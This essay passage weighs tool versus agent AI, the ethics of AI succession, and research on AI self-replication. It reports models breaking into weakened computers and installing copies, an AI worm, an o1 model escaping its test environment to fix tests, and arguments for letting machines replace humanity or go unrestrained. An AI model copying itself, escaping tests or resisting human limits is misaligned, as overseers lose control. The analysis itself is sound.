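Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to people grow as control passes to the system, partly because errors compound. By Aguirre's arithmetic, a 20-step task comes out right only about half the time even if each step is 97 percent reliable. Mitchell and colleagues still think semi-autonomous systems offer the best balance of benefit and risk. A blind person, for example, might want an agent's help on a busy staircase, and that help would be worthless if someone else had to approve each action.

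Their line is hard to apply to present software. The table puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding assistants. Their written definition covers only systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". An assistant that can run any code, but only on a sealed test computer, is at the top level according to the table but not the definition, so how well the computer is sealed matters more than the assistant's level.

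*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* applies a distinction that the social critic Ivan Illich made before modern AI. Convivial tools extend people's abilities and stay under their control, while industrial tools make people dependent. A bicycle is convivial because it goes where the rider wants. Cars also go where the driver wants, but people come to depend on them when a city is rebuilt so that everyday errands require driving. The paper concludes that AI can be convivial as a specialised tool, but not as an agent that makes decisions on people's behalf.

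Illich's test doesn't sort AI systems quite so neatly. A satnav doesn't steer the car, yet drivers who rely on it may lose the ability to find their own way. An oracle that ran only in one company's data centres could leave every laboratory in the world dependent on that company. The agent on the staircase, however, would give its owner more freedom. The test does account for a danger that the other designs miss, which is that people can lose control to a tool's owner, or to their own habits, even when the tool is completely passive.

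The same paper warns of the rebound effect, in which a factory that becomes more efficient makes more goods instead of using fewer materials. Tool AI could therefore help people use more land, and only limits on the resources themselves would address that.

### Why tools might become agents

The best-known objection to all these designs, from Gwern's essay, is that tools will lose to agents because agents earn more and learn better.

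The argument about earnings starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *h* of a job's time is spent on a part that can't be sped up, the whole job can never become more than 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a job needs an hour of computing and an hour of human checking, making the computer 100 times faster still leaves a job that takes an hour and 36 seconds. Removing the human would have halved the original time, but it would cut the new time by 99 percent. So as the machine gets faster, removing the person saves a larger share of the remaining time.

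The same pattern appeared in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, weaker players won by picking well among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects the human role to decline similarly in other fields, as people who only approve a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them. He adds that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that commercial and military rivals will always be tempted to do without human overseers.

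Customers, besides, want results. Nobody opens a map for the pleasure of good directions. They want to be at the dentist's.

The second argument is that a learner that chooses its own questions can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 at which a vaccine spoils. A fixed plan that tests every whole degree takes 99 tests, but a chemist who starts at 50 and uses each result to halve the remaining range needs seven. Gwern finds that models throughout AI likewise do better when they can choose which part of an input to study, how long to think, which examples to train on and what new data to collect.

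AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, where it reached positions that had never appeared in those games or any other human game. Recordings can be even less useful for training a robot arm. A million recordings of random arm movements might not include one successful grip, so a system that only studied them would have nothing to learn from. It has to learn by trial and error instead.

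There is also a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool.

Other writers add that tools may not remain tools even if buyers want them to. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan would have to consider everything its owner has, including the tool itself. A brilliant adviser asked how to run a warehouse, for example, might truthfully answer that the adviser should run it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that engineers cannot get docile systems just by wanting them, because training a system to be effective also makes it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

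### What the defenders can answer

By Amdahl's law, the time saved by removing human supervision depends on how much of the total time it takes up. In share trading, where microseconds count, waiting for a human supervisor is too slow. But a new drug may take ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy, mostly because patients take time to get better or worse. If human reviews of the AI's work take four weeks of those ten years, removing the reviewers would save less than 1 percent of the time. Supervision adds little delay to slow processes like this one, and many of the benefits people most want from AI are in medicine.

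A machine can also do some of the supervising. A guardrail of the kind Bengio and colleagues suggest could check an agent's actions about as fast as the agent proposes them. That would remove the bottleneck, but it would also remove the person, leaving an autonomous agent with a safety device. Scientist AI can therefore support either a policy of doing without powerful agents or one of making them safer to use.

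Much of what Gwern counts as action in learning is harmless. A model that picks its own training photographs doesn't gain control over anything outside its training. AlphaGo was an agent only on a Go board, and the chemist's seven tests don't need an agent, since a program could name each temperature and wait for a person to report the result. Experiments that depend on thousands of fast attempts are different, because nobody will stand beside a robot arm and approve each grasp. Keeping the arm in a locked room would be nearly as safe, though.

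The short proof compares how well tools and agents perform and leaves out what they might do wrong. Extra options are worth having only if the owner trusts whoever holds them. By the proof's reasoning, a company should let every employee sign cheques of any size, because an employee can always choose not to.

Drexler answered the economic argument by saying he expected narrow services to win in the market, Gwern notes, even given the advantages of agency. Since 2019, the market has largely gone the other way. Companies now sell general models that work as agents, because customers pay for them. Gwern allows that laws and fear of disaster may slow the change, but says "the pressure will always be there."

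### What agents have achieved

In September 2026, agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it could. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 autonomous agents had done the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes the company's timings of 88 hours for the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

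If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. No committee could have approved each step of that work. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is cheap compared with paying a person for 440 years.

But people also played a large part. By OpenAI's account, staff chose the problems, moved agents onto this one, gave them a result about the related Euler equations and passed insights between groups. The agents had almost no say in what to look for, though they had a great deal of freedom in how to look for a proof. Scientific American reported that the method the AI used, known as forcing, came originally from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

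Results in everyday research are less dramatic. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

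These figures show that agents are improving quickly, but not that people should stop checking their work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. Without agents, the work takes 300 hours. At October's success rate, people spend 50 hours checking and 162 hours redoing the 54 failures, for a total of 212 hours. At March's rate, the total is 281 hours. The saving therefore rose from 6 percent to 29 percent in seven months, with a person checking every result. A laboratory that skipped the checks would save more time, but it would have 54 failures it couldn't identify.

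### What bounded systems have achieved

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is the favourite example of people who prefer tools. It predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of building blocks and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 AlphaFold had produced predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of its makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It has no goals beyond predicting the shape of the protein it is given. It is also small. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023.

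AlphaFold succeeded partly because biologists had already posed a precise question, spent decades collecting answers it could learn from, and run a regular contest to test new methods. Few problems are so well prepared. For Alzheimer's disease, a narrow system has no archive of cured cases to study, and working out the right question may take broader intelligence.

A humbler example is a trial Utah began on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then reviews a weekly sample.

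The trial supports both sides. The list keeps the system narrow, so even a bad decision should lead to nothing worse than the wrong cream, and a patient in a remote town gets treatment sooner. But the doctor's role shrinks on a schedule, much as Gwern would predict, because an AI that needed a doctor for every patient would save doctors little time. By the end the system is fairly autonomous, and its safety comes from the short list. Limits on scope can evidently provide some of the safety that people usually expect from limits on autonomy.

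### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

AI systems that carry out long mathematical projects are the hardest to place between tools and agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, but in a form that only specialists could check. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the new version in 11 days.

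A tool that waited for approval at each step could not have done this. Suppose 50 agents each took one step a minute. They would take 792,000 steps in 11 days, and a researcher who spent ten seconds approving each step would need 92 days without sleep. So the project did need agents that worked mostly unwatched.

Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not require agents that set their own goals, because the theorem was more than 350 years old and mathematicians had already proved it. The agents needed no money and no power over anyone outside the project. People did not have to trust them either, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches Fermat's, a proof that passes the checker is correct even if the program that wrote it was trying to cheat.

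| | Who set the goal | Who chose the steps | What checked the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Its users | A fixed program | Laboratory experiments |
| Utah's prescriber | The company and the state | The AI, from a short list | Physicians, less often as the trial goes on |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | People at Anthropic | Dozens of agents | A proof checker |
| Navier–Stokes | Staff at OpenAI | About 10,000 agents | A proof checker |

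The last two rows are good evidence for assigning AI long tasks under direction, but weak evidence for giving it open-ended autonomy. They are also about the most favourable cases available, since few other fields have anything like a proof checker. An agent that ran a hospital for 11 days would make thousands of decisions whose effects might take years to appear.

A checker also inspects only the finished work. Setting an agent's goal doesn't control the steps it takes, and the models behind the hacking disclosures of July 2026 had assigned tasks too. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the agents that produced it had stayed off other people's computers. To know that, the researcher needs a sealed environment, or a record of what the agents did and time to read it.

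### What a tool-only policy would cost

How much society would give up depends heavily on what the policy forbids. A strict version would require a person to approve every consequential action. Aguirre's version would forbid only systems that are highly autonomous, general and superhuman at once.

| Benefit | If people must approve each action | If only the triple combination is forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
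| Protein-structure prediction | Kept | Kept |
| Acne prescriptions without a doctor | Lost | Kept |
| Driverless taxis | Lost | Kept, if the system is narrow enough |
| Large computer-checked proofs | Delayed, perhaps by many years | Uncertain |
| Instant defence against cyberattacks | Mostly lost | Kept in narrow forms |
| A research team of superhuman AI scientists that needs no supervision | Lost | Lost |

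The agents that write the proofs may fall inside Aguirre's forbidden region, because they run on general models, work for days without approval and are better than most mathematicians at the task. Whether they do depends on where the law sets each threshold and on whether a sealed workspace counts as a limit on autonomy.

*Keep the Future Human* says that society may lose "surprisingly little" by waiting, but accepts that a cure for all diseases will take longer and calls this a real drawback. Aguirre argues that waiting is still the better choice because almost everyone will get to enjoy superintelligence if it later proves safe, whereas a disaster could not be undone. People who die in the meantime, about 60 million a year from all causes, would miss out.

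Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a tool-only policy that delayed a complete cure by ten years would lead to roughly 100 million deaths, equal to about 1.2 percent of the people now alive. Counting deaths alone, the delay would be worth it if the policy cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 1.2 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent and thinks the policy would halve it should readily accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should not, unless other species or future generations also count.

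## Whether losing natural life to machines would be wrong

Since the 1980s, a few well-known AI researchers have argued that people should welcome machines as their successors.

### Children made of silicon

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to learn to maintain, copy and improve themselves. He wrote that humanity would then be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and human DNA would "find itself out of a job." He didn't regard this as a tragedy, because the machines would carry on human culture, which he thought biology served badly. Much of what a person learns is lost when they die, even though their genes usually survive in relatives.

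His later book, *Robot* (1999), calls intelligent machines "children of our minds". *The Futurist* (1999) reported that he foresaw a long, comfortable retirement for humanity, though perhaps with the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, said in a 2023 talk that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession," according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He told the magazine that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans."

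In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. His reasons were that nobody governs the world for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with the resources and power. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that succession would be good. David Shapiro (2026), who used to hold the succession view, makes this point in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, where he calls it a non sequitur to conclude that superior beings must take over.

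Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the change. He thinks designed beings are the next great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but he expects designers to understand what they make and be able to improve it. Present AI fits this description poorly. He also says people can choose whether to regard such machines as offspring to be proud of. Patel answered that kinship is little reason to welcome successors, since nobody would happily leave the future to the Nazis just because they were human.

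In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents accept that their children will replace them, but this usually happens as the parents grow old, and it doesn't require other people's children or other species to disappear too.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks a machine would deserve to take over if it were a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks expecting an "eternal hominid kingdom" is a fantasy. He wants to preserve "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. But nobody has said how to measure it, so nobody can check whether a given machine has more of it than a rainforest.

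The astronomer Martin Rees gave an interview for *Worthy Successor*, a series on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory. According to the episode's description, Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone, and that wasting the chance to seed a more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species. The episode's title adds that people should step aside if the machines are conscious.

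Supporters of succession also disagree about who should replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want new machines to replace humanity from those who want to become digital themselves. Torres expects biological humans to die out either way, because digital beings would have no reason to spend resources on a species they no longer needed. People who became digital might survive, if a digital copy of someone really is that person, but the bacteria in their gut would not.

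*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas spread partly because dwelling on human failings makes humanity's replacement seem less tragic, which may ease the minds of people whose work could bring it about. That might explain why someone believes in succession, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

A better objection is that continuity of mind covers only a small part of natural life. Machines trained on human writing might carry on mathematics and jokes, but not the lives of nonhuman species such as herons.

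### The charge of prejudice

According to Jacobin, Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist". The word comes from the animal rights movement and describes giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The argument is that if a machine felt exactly the pain a person feels, its pain would matter just as much, and favouring the person for being made of carbon rather than silicon would be like favouring someone for their skin colour.

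Someone can accept all of this and still object to displacement. Equal worth gives a machine a claim not to be mistreated, but not a claim to places where others already live. A neighbour who is as good a person as you, or a better one, still isn't entitled to your house.

To justify displacement, a defender of succession must also claim that superior beings deserve priority. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings might one day deserve priority over people, as people do over frogs. One possibility is a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any human. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that such beings could acquire a legitimate claim to scarce resources, even to humanity's detriment. But most people who would save a child before a frog would still want a good reason to destroy the frog's habitat. The same principle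 would also require a successor that took over because it was superior to give way to anything better.

Other critics of succession defend favouring one's own kind. A commenter on *There are two moral worldviews* compares this to valuing your own family above other people's without expecting them to do the same. The comparison is reasonable, but people have also used loyalty to their own kind to excuse slavery and conquest. Putting your own children first does not entitle you to harm your neighbours. Partiality therefore justifies declining to build successors more easily than it justifies destroying conscious machines that already exist.

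### Reasons to protect natural life

The narrowest reason it would be wrong is that people want to stay alive and run their own affairs. Killing eight billion people to make room for machines would wrong them, however wonderful the machines were. But an interest in survival doesn't rule out people freely ceasing to have children and leaving the planet to machines, because nobody would die early.

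An interest in self-government also rules out handovers that leave people alive and comfortable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such idea, popular among AI researchers in San Francisco, in which a benevolent AI decides where people's civilisation is going. Forethought published a defence of handing over to AI, on the grounds that it is likely to be more virtuous and make better decisions. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people." If he means that everyone must agree, the people who refuse could hold up succession indefinitely.

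Human interests are a reason to protect a species only if people need it or care about it. That is true of bees, but probably not of a worm that lives in deep-sea mud.

A second reason is that animals can suffer and enjoy themselves, and their experiences matter whether or not people care about them. This is a reason to protect herons and probably octopuses, but it applies to an oak only because of the animals that live in it.

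The philosopher Paul Taylor went further in his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*. He argued that every organism has a good of its own, which it pursues in its own way, and that moral agents therefore owe it respect. Water is good for an oak even though the oak feels nothing, whereas oil is good for a car only because somebody wants the car to run. Taylor denied that humans are superior to other organisms and suggested that the rest of the living world would be better off without them, although he accepted that humans may defend themselves.

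Anyone who wants to protect both people and nature faces a difficulty. The New York Review of Books describes the critic Adam Kirsch's argument that environmental pessimists and technological enthusiasts, though seemingly opposed, both welcome the end of humanity's reign and differ over what should succeed it. Lynch and Wells argue that ethics is mainly about how to act, so anyone who seriously gives nature the same standing as people has to be prepared to sacrifice people to it. They call this implication "chilling".

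Taylor's view may also protect the machines. He left open whether self-regulating machines could have a good of their own. A factory that people run for profit serves their purposes, as a car does. But if machines evolved for thousands of generations without people, as Müller and colleagues fear, each machine's parts would serve its own continuation, much as an oak's parts do.

### The last man

The best-known argument that nature matters apart from people is a thought experiment that Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) published in 1973. The last man on Earth, knowing that humanity will end with him, spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. The Ethics Centre notes that this seems wrong but that traditional ethical theories struggle to explain why. There is no other person for him to harm, and he causes no suffering.

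Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, answer the objection that morality by definition concerns only people. They argue that such a definition needs justification, and that ordinary usage doesn't restrict words like "moral" and "value" in this way.

It is less clear what the example proves. In *The Last Man*, Lamb examines what it does and doesn't show. One doubt is that people may be reacting to the man's character. They can condemn him as a vandal for spending his last years exterminating moss without believing that moss has value in itself.

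Suppose that the last man is a kind person rather than a vandal, and that he leaves a self-repairing factory running when he dies. Over the next thousand years, it spreads across the land and kills everything. If the result still seems terrible, the man's character can't be the whole explanation. This version is also closer to the concern behind the case for limits. A factory without a mind does nothing wrong, any more than an ice age does, but the result could still be a disaster, and building the factory could be wrong.

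### Successors with nobody inside

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with highly advanced technology and great wealth in which nothing is conscious, so nobody is there to benefit. He called it "a Disneyland without children." Many supporters of succession would consider this the worst failure, because everything they hoped to pass on would be lost.

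| Reason to care | If the successors are conscious | If they are not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human survival and self-government | Wrong if imposed, acceptable if people freely agree | The same, but people have less reason to agree |
| The experiences of animals and people | Depends on whether the machines' gains exceed the losses | A total loss, unless life contains more suffering than enjoyment |
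| Every organism's own good (Taylor) | Wrong, though the machines may have claims too | Still wrong |
| Nature's own value (Routley) | A great loss, whatever the machines feel | A great loss |
| Continuity of mind (the succession view) | Acceptable or good | Mostly a failure |

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes that current AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are mistaken, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in a way that isn't obvious. Future systems might clearly meet those requirements.

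If digital minds had welfare, adding it up could lead to an alarming conclusion. *Eigenism* (2026) considers a hundred trillion barely happy digital minds. If each had a welfare of 0.01 on an invented scale, and each of eight billion people had a welfare of 80, the digital minds would have more welfare in total (1 trillion, compared with 640 billion).

- People: 8 billion × 80 = 640 billion
- Digital minds: 100 trillion × 0.01 = 1 trillion

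A utilitarian who maximizes total welfare would have to prefer the digital minds if there were room for only one population. A utilitarian who maximizes average welfare would choose the people, but would also have to replace them all with a single ecstatic machine. *Eigenism* avoids both results by giving new minds weight only as they become connected to the rest of the community. This protects people from a sudden influx of unconnected minds, but it seems to offer little to wild animals that don't interact with anyone.

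Machine consciousness could also be a reason against limits. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton has warned against restraining AI agents to inferior status. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that if AI systems are persons, with higher mental faculties as well as feelings, they deserve more than they would if they were only sentient. Limiting the autonomy of such a person might be a serious wrong. But a law against building such machines would wrong none of them, because none would exist, just as a couple who decide against having a child don't wrong the child. People who worry about the rights of machines therefore have a reason to want limits before such machines are built.

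### Suffering in the wild

Nature is not obviously worth preserving for the sake of the animals in it. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, but if the population is stable, only about two of her offspring over her lifetime will survive to breed. Most of the others starve or are eaten very young. Scientists don't know whether a cod larva can suffer, but many larger animals can. Darwin wrote in 1860 that he could not believe a benevolent God had designed wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive.

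If nature contains more suffering than enjoyment, someone who cares only about experiences might welcome its replacement by machines that feel nothing. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of how suffering and enjoyment would evolve to argue that suffering probably predominates. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model, and the corrected version doesn't show which predominates.

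This uncertainty makes it rash to celebrate the end of wild nature. People can also reduce some wild suffering without removing the animals, as vets did when they vaccinated foxes against rabies. Conscious machines might suffer too, and their numbers could grow quickly because software is easy to copy. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* mentions the fear of an "explosion of suffering" among them. Anyone troubled by the suffering of wild animals should want good evidence about how the machines feel before welcoming them as replacements.

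The objection doesn't affect Taylor's view, because an organism can have a good of its own even if its life is miserable. It weakens the case based on animals' feelings, but nobody can say by how much.

### Who is driving the bulldozer

People have been displacing natural life for thousands of years without AI. In 2020, Emily Elhacham and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science compared the mass of everything humans have made and still use with the dry mass of all living things. In 1900, the human-made mass was about 3 percent of the living mass. The two became equal in 2020, give or take six years, at roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes each. Buildings and roads now weigh more than all trees and shrubs, and plastic weighs twice as much as all animals. On average, people produce more than their own body weight in new material every week.

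Weight is an odd measure of displacement, because a wheat field that replaces a prairie adds almost nothing to human-made mass, while a dam adds millions of tonnes in one valley. The team also estimates that humans have roughly halved the total mass of plants since farming began, which is more informative.

If displacing natural life is a reason to restrict machines, it is hard to see why only autonomous ones should be restricted. A bulldozer does the same damage to a pond and its newts whether or not someone is driving it.

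Defenders of limits can say that displacement by autonomous machines would be irreversible. Any extinction is irreversible, including the great auk's after hunters killed the last known birds in 1844, but humans have so far left enough natural life for much of it to recover. Forest, for example, has returned to most of New England since farmers abandoned their fields there. If machines displaced all natural life, no such recovery would be possible.

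They can also say that people would lose the power to stop the destruction of natural life. By the 1950s, whalers had reduced the humpback whales that breed off Brazil to about 450. Governments restricted whaling, and there are now about 25,000. This recovery was possible because governments could make whalers stop, which they could not do with machines beyond human control. This is the best of the three replies because it singles out autonomy. But the power to stop only helps natural life if people use it, and the clearing of the Amazon has continued for decades although governments could have stopped it.

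The last reply is about scale. Human-made mass has doubled roughly every 20 years, and at that rate it takes 66 years to grow tenfold. Self-copying factories that doubled every two years would take less than seven years, which is hardly long enough to pass and enforce a law. But factories that grew this fast on their owners' orders would displace just as much natural life. The remedy is to limit how much land, energy and material any machine may use, whoever controls it.

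### Limits or caution

The most direct reason to limit AI autonomy is to protect human survival and self-government, because machines that people cannot overrule threaten both. Protecting them is also some reason to limit general intelligence, if it helps machines escape control.

The views of Taylor and Routley make displacement a more serious matter, but they also imply that building car parks is wrong. Someone who holds these views should want limits on the resources machines use, and limits on autonomy mainly so that people can still stop the machines. The views give little reason to restrict general intelligence for its own sake, since a program that could answer any question but stayed in one building would displace very little natural life.

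Concern for animals' experiences supports limits on AI if most wild animals' lives are worth living, or if people would improve those lives more than machines would. Both conditions are plausible but uncertain.

The succession view can support considerable caution about what replaces natural life. Suppose, for illustration, that natural life has a value of 1, that conscious successors would have a value of 10 and unconscious ones 0, and that there is a 20 percent chance the successors would be conscious. Replacing natural life at once has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1 for never replacing it. But waiting to find out, and replacing natural life only if the machines are conscious, has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. This assumes that waiting loses no value and that scientists can eventually determine whether the machines are conscious. On those assumptions,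 even someone who would welcome conscious successors should oppose building machines that could take over before that is known. By the same reasoning, they should support the replacement if the machines prove to be conscious.

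## Whether AI systems can already copy and sustain themselves

Machines that stopped working soon after people stopped maintaining them would pose little threat to natural life. Since late 2024, researchers have tested parts of the first two steps in the case for limits, self-copying and self-interest. Success rates have risen quickly, but researchers count very different achievements as self-replication.

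A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The file does nothing until other software runs it, and an agent also needs a program that lets the model issue commands, so copying the weights alone does not produce a working agent. A system would have to pass through five successive stages before it could do without people altogether.

| Rung | What the system must do | Evidence as of December 2026 |
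| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying files | Duplicate its own weights and software | Routine |
| Running on new machines | Get the copy working on another computer | Frequent in tests with weak targets, no publicly known spread outside them |
| Paying for computing | Earn or steal enough computing to keep running | Theft works in tests, but earning a living is almost untested |
| Varying and inheriting | Pass on differences that affect how well copies do | Early signs in small experiments |
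| Making chips and power plants | Replace its own hardware and energy supply | None |

### The first copies

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to replicate themselves and gave them software for running commands. A model from Meta made a separate working copy of itself in half its trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90 percent. International statements on AI safety had listed self-replication among the few lines that AI should never cross, and the researchers thought these models had crossed it. However, neither model had to break into anything, so the result covered little more than the most basic level of self-replication.

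The UK's AI Security Institute took the problem apart in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in April 2025. The tests cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on other computers and staying there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 types of task. But the score counted a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

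1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

which reaches 50 percent when *p* is only about 7 percent. RepliBench also scored the skills separately, and a chain of skills is harder than any one of them. A model with an even chance at each of four stages would get through all four about 6 percent of the time.

### Breaking into prepared computers

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process by giving AI agents a single instruction to break into another computer and set up a working model there. They published the results as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. They had made the target computers easy to break into, with one simple weakness each and none of the defences a company would normally have, and they told the agents where to find the target.

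| Model | Released | Attempts that left a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, so it left a working copy in only 15 percent of all its runs, while Opus 4.6 refused four times and left one in 72 percent.

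The 81 percent result measures how often Opus 4.6 installed a different model, not how often it copied itself. Claude and GPT models run in data centres and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to install. Qwen models did copy themselves, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33 percent.

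An AI model's copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, researchers rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The model broke into the second computer and installed itself there, and each new copy did the same to the next computer. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Such chains were unreliable. When the researchers tested the larger Qwen model one link at a time, it succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at the first link, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third.

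Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, then used more realistic targets. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they built a worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects and plans a separate attack on each new target. They released it on a test network of mixed computers and smaller devices with weaknesses common in real companies. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, the worm found a weakness about 80 percent of the time, exploited that weakness 53 percent of the time, and then copied itself 88 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 37 percent for a complete attack. The team had supplied ready-made tools for every stage, including copying.

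A success rate of 37 percent is more worrying in a worm than in a single agent, because new copies can retry a target where earlier ones failed. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 90 percent of the time. The attempts probably would not be fully independent, since a machine defended well enough to stop one copy is likely to stop other copies of the same model.

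### Television boxes and smart ovens

Many computers on the internet are much weaker than the ones in these tests. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 12, 2026) reported Anthropic's experiments on whether AI could spread across cheap household devices.

They first checked whether such devices could run a useful model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes how they split a Google model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together the boxes could run it. Their speed was 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

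In another experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. This adaptability is the main advantage over an ordinary worm, which usually fails on devices its author did not plan for.

The main test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. They had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No smaller open-weight model completed the task, though several could do individual steps. Zhou and Freeman forecast that a smaller model would match GLM-5.2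 by the end of 2026, based on how fast small models had been improving.

That forecast matters more than the headline result because self-replication on household devices needs a single model that is small enough to fit and capable enough to copy itself. GLM-5.2 could do the work, but it is far too big for a TV box. It installed a different model on each machine, which had only 8 billion parameters according to 华尔街见闻. Zhou and Freeman thought small replicators might be possible soon after small models caught up, a less precise prediction than the one about ability.

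### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, thinks Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he complains that the researchers' software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. Even with these advantages, Kurtzer says, the experiment did not show what its headline suggested.

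He is right that a test on a network without passwords is weak evidence of how often an attack would work against a well-run bank. It is better evidence for household gadgets, whose owners often never change the factory settings. His objection applies less to the Toronto worm, because its targets had weaknesses that companies do leave unfixed. But nobody has tested any of these systems against an alert security team that was free to respond.

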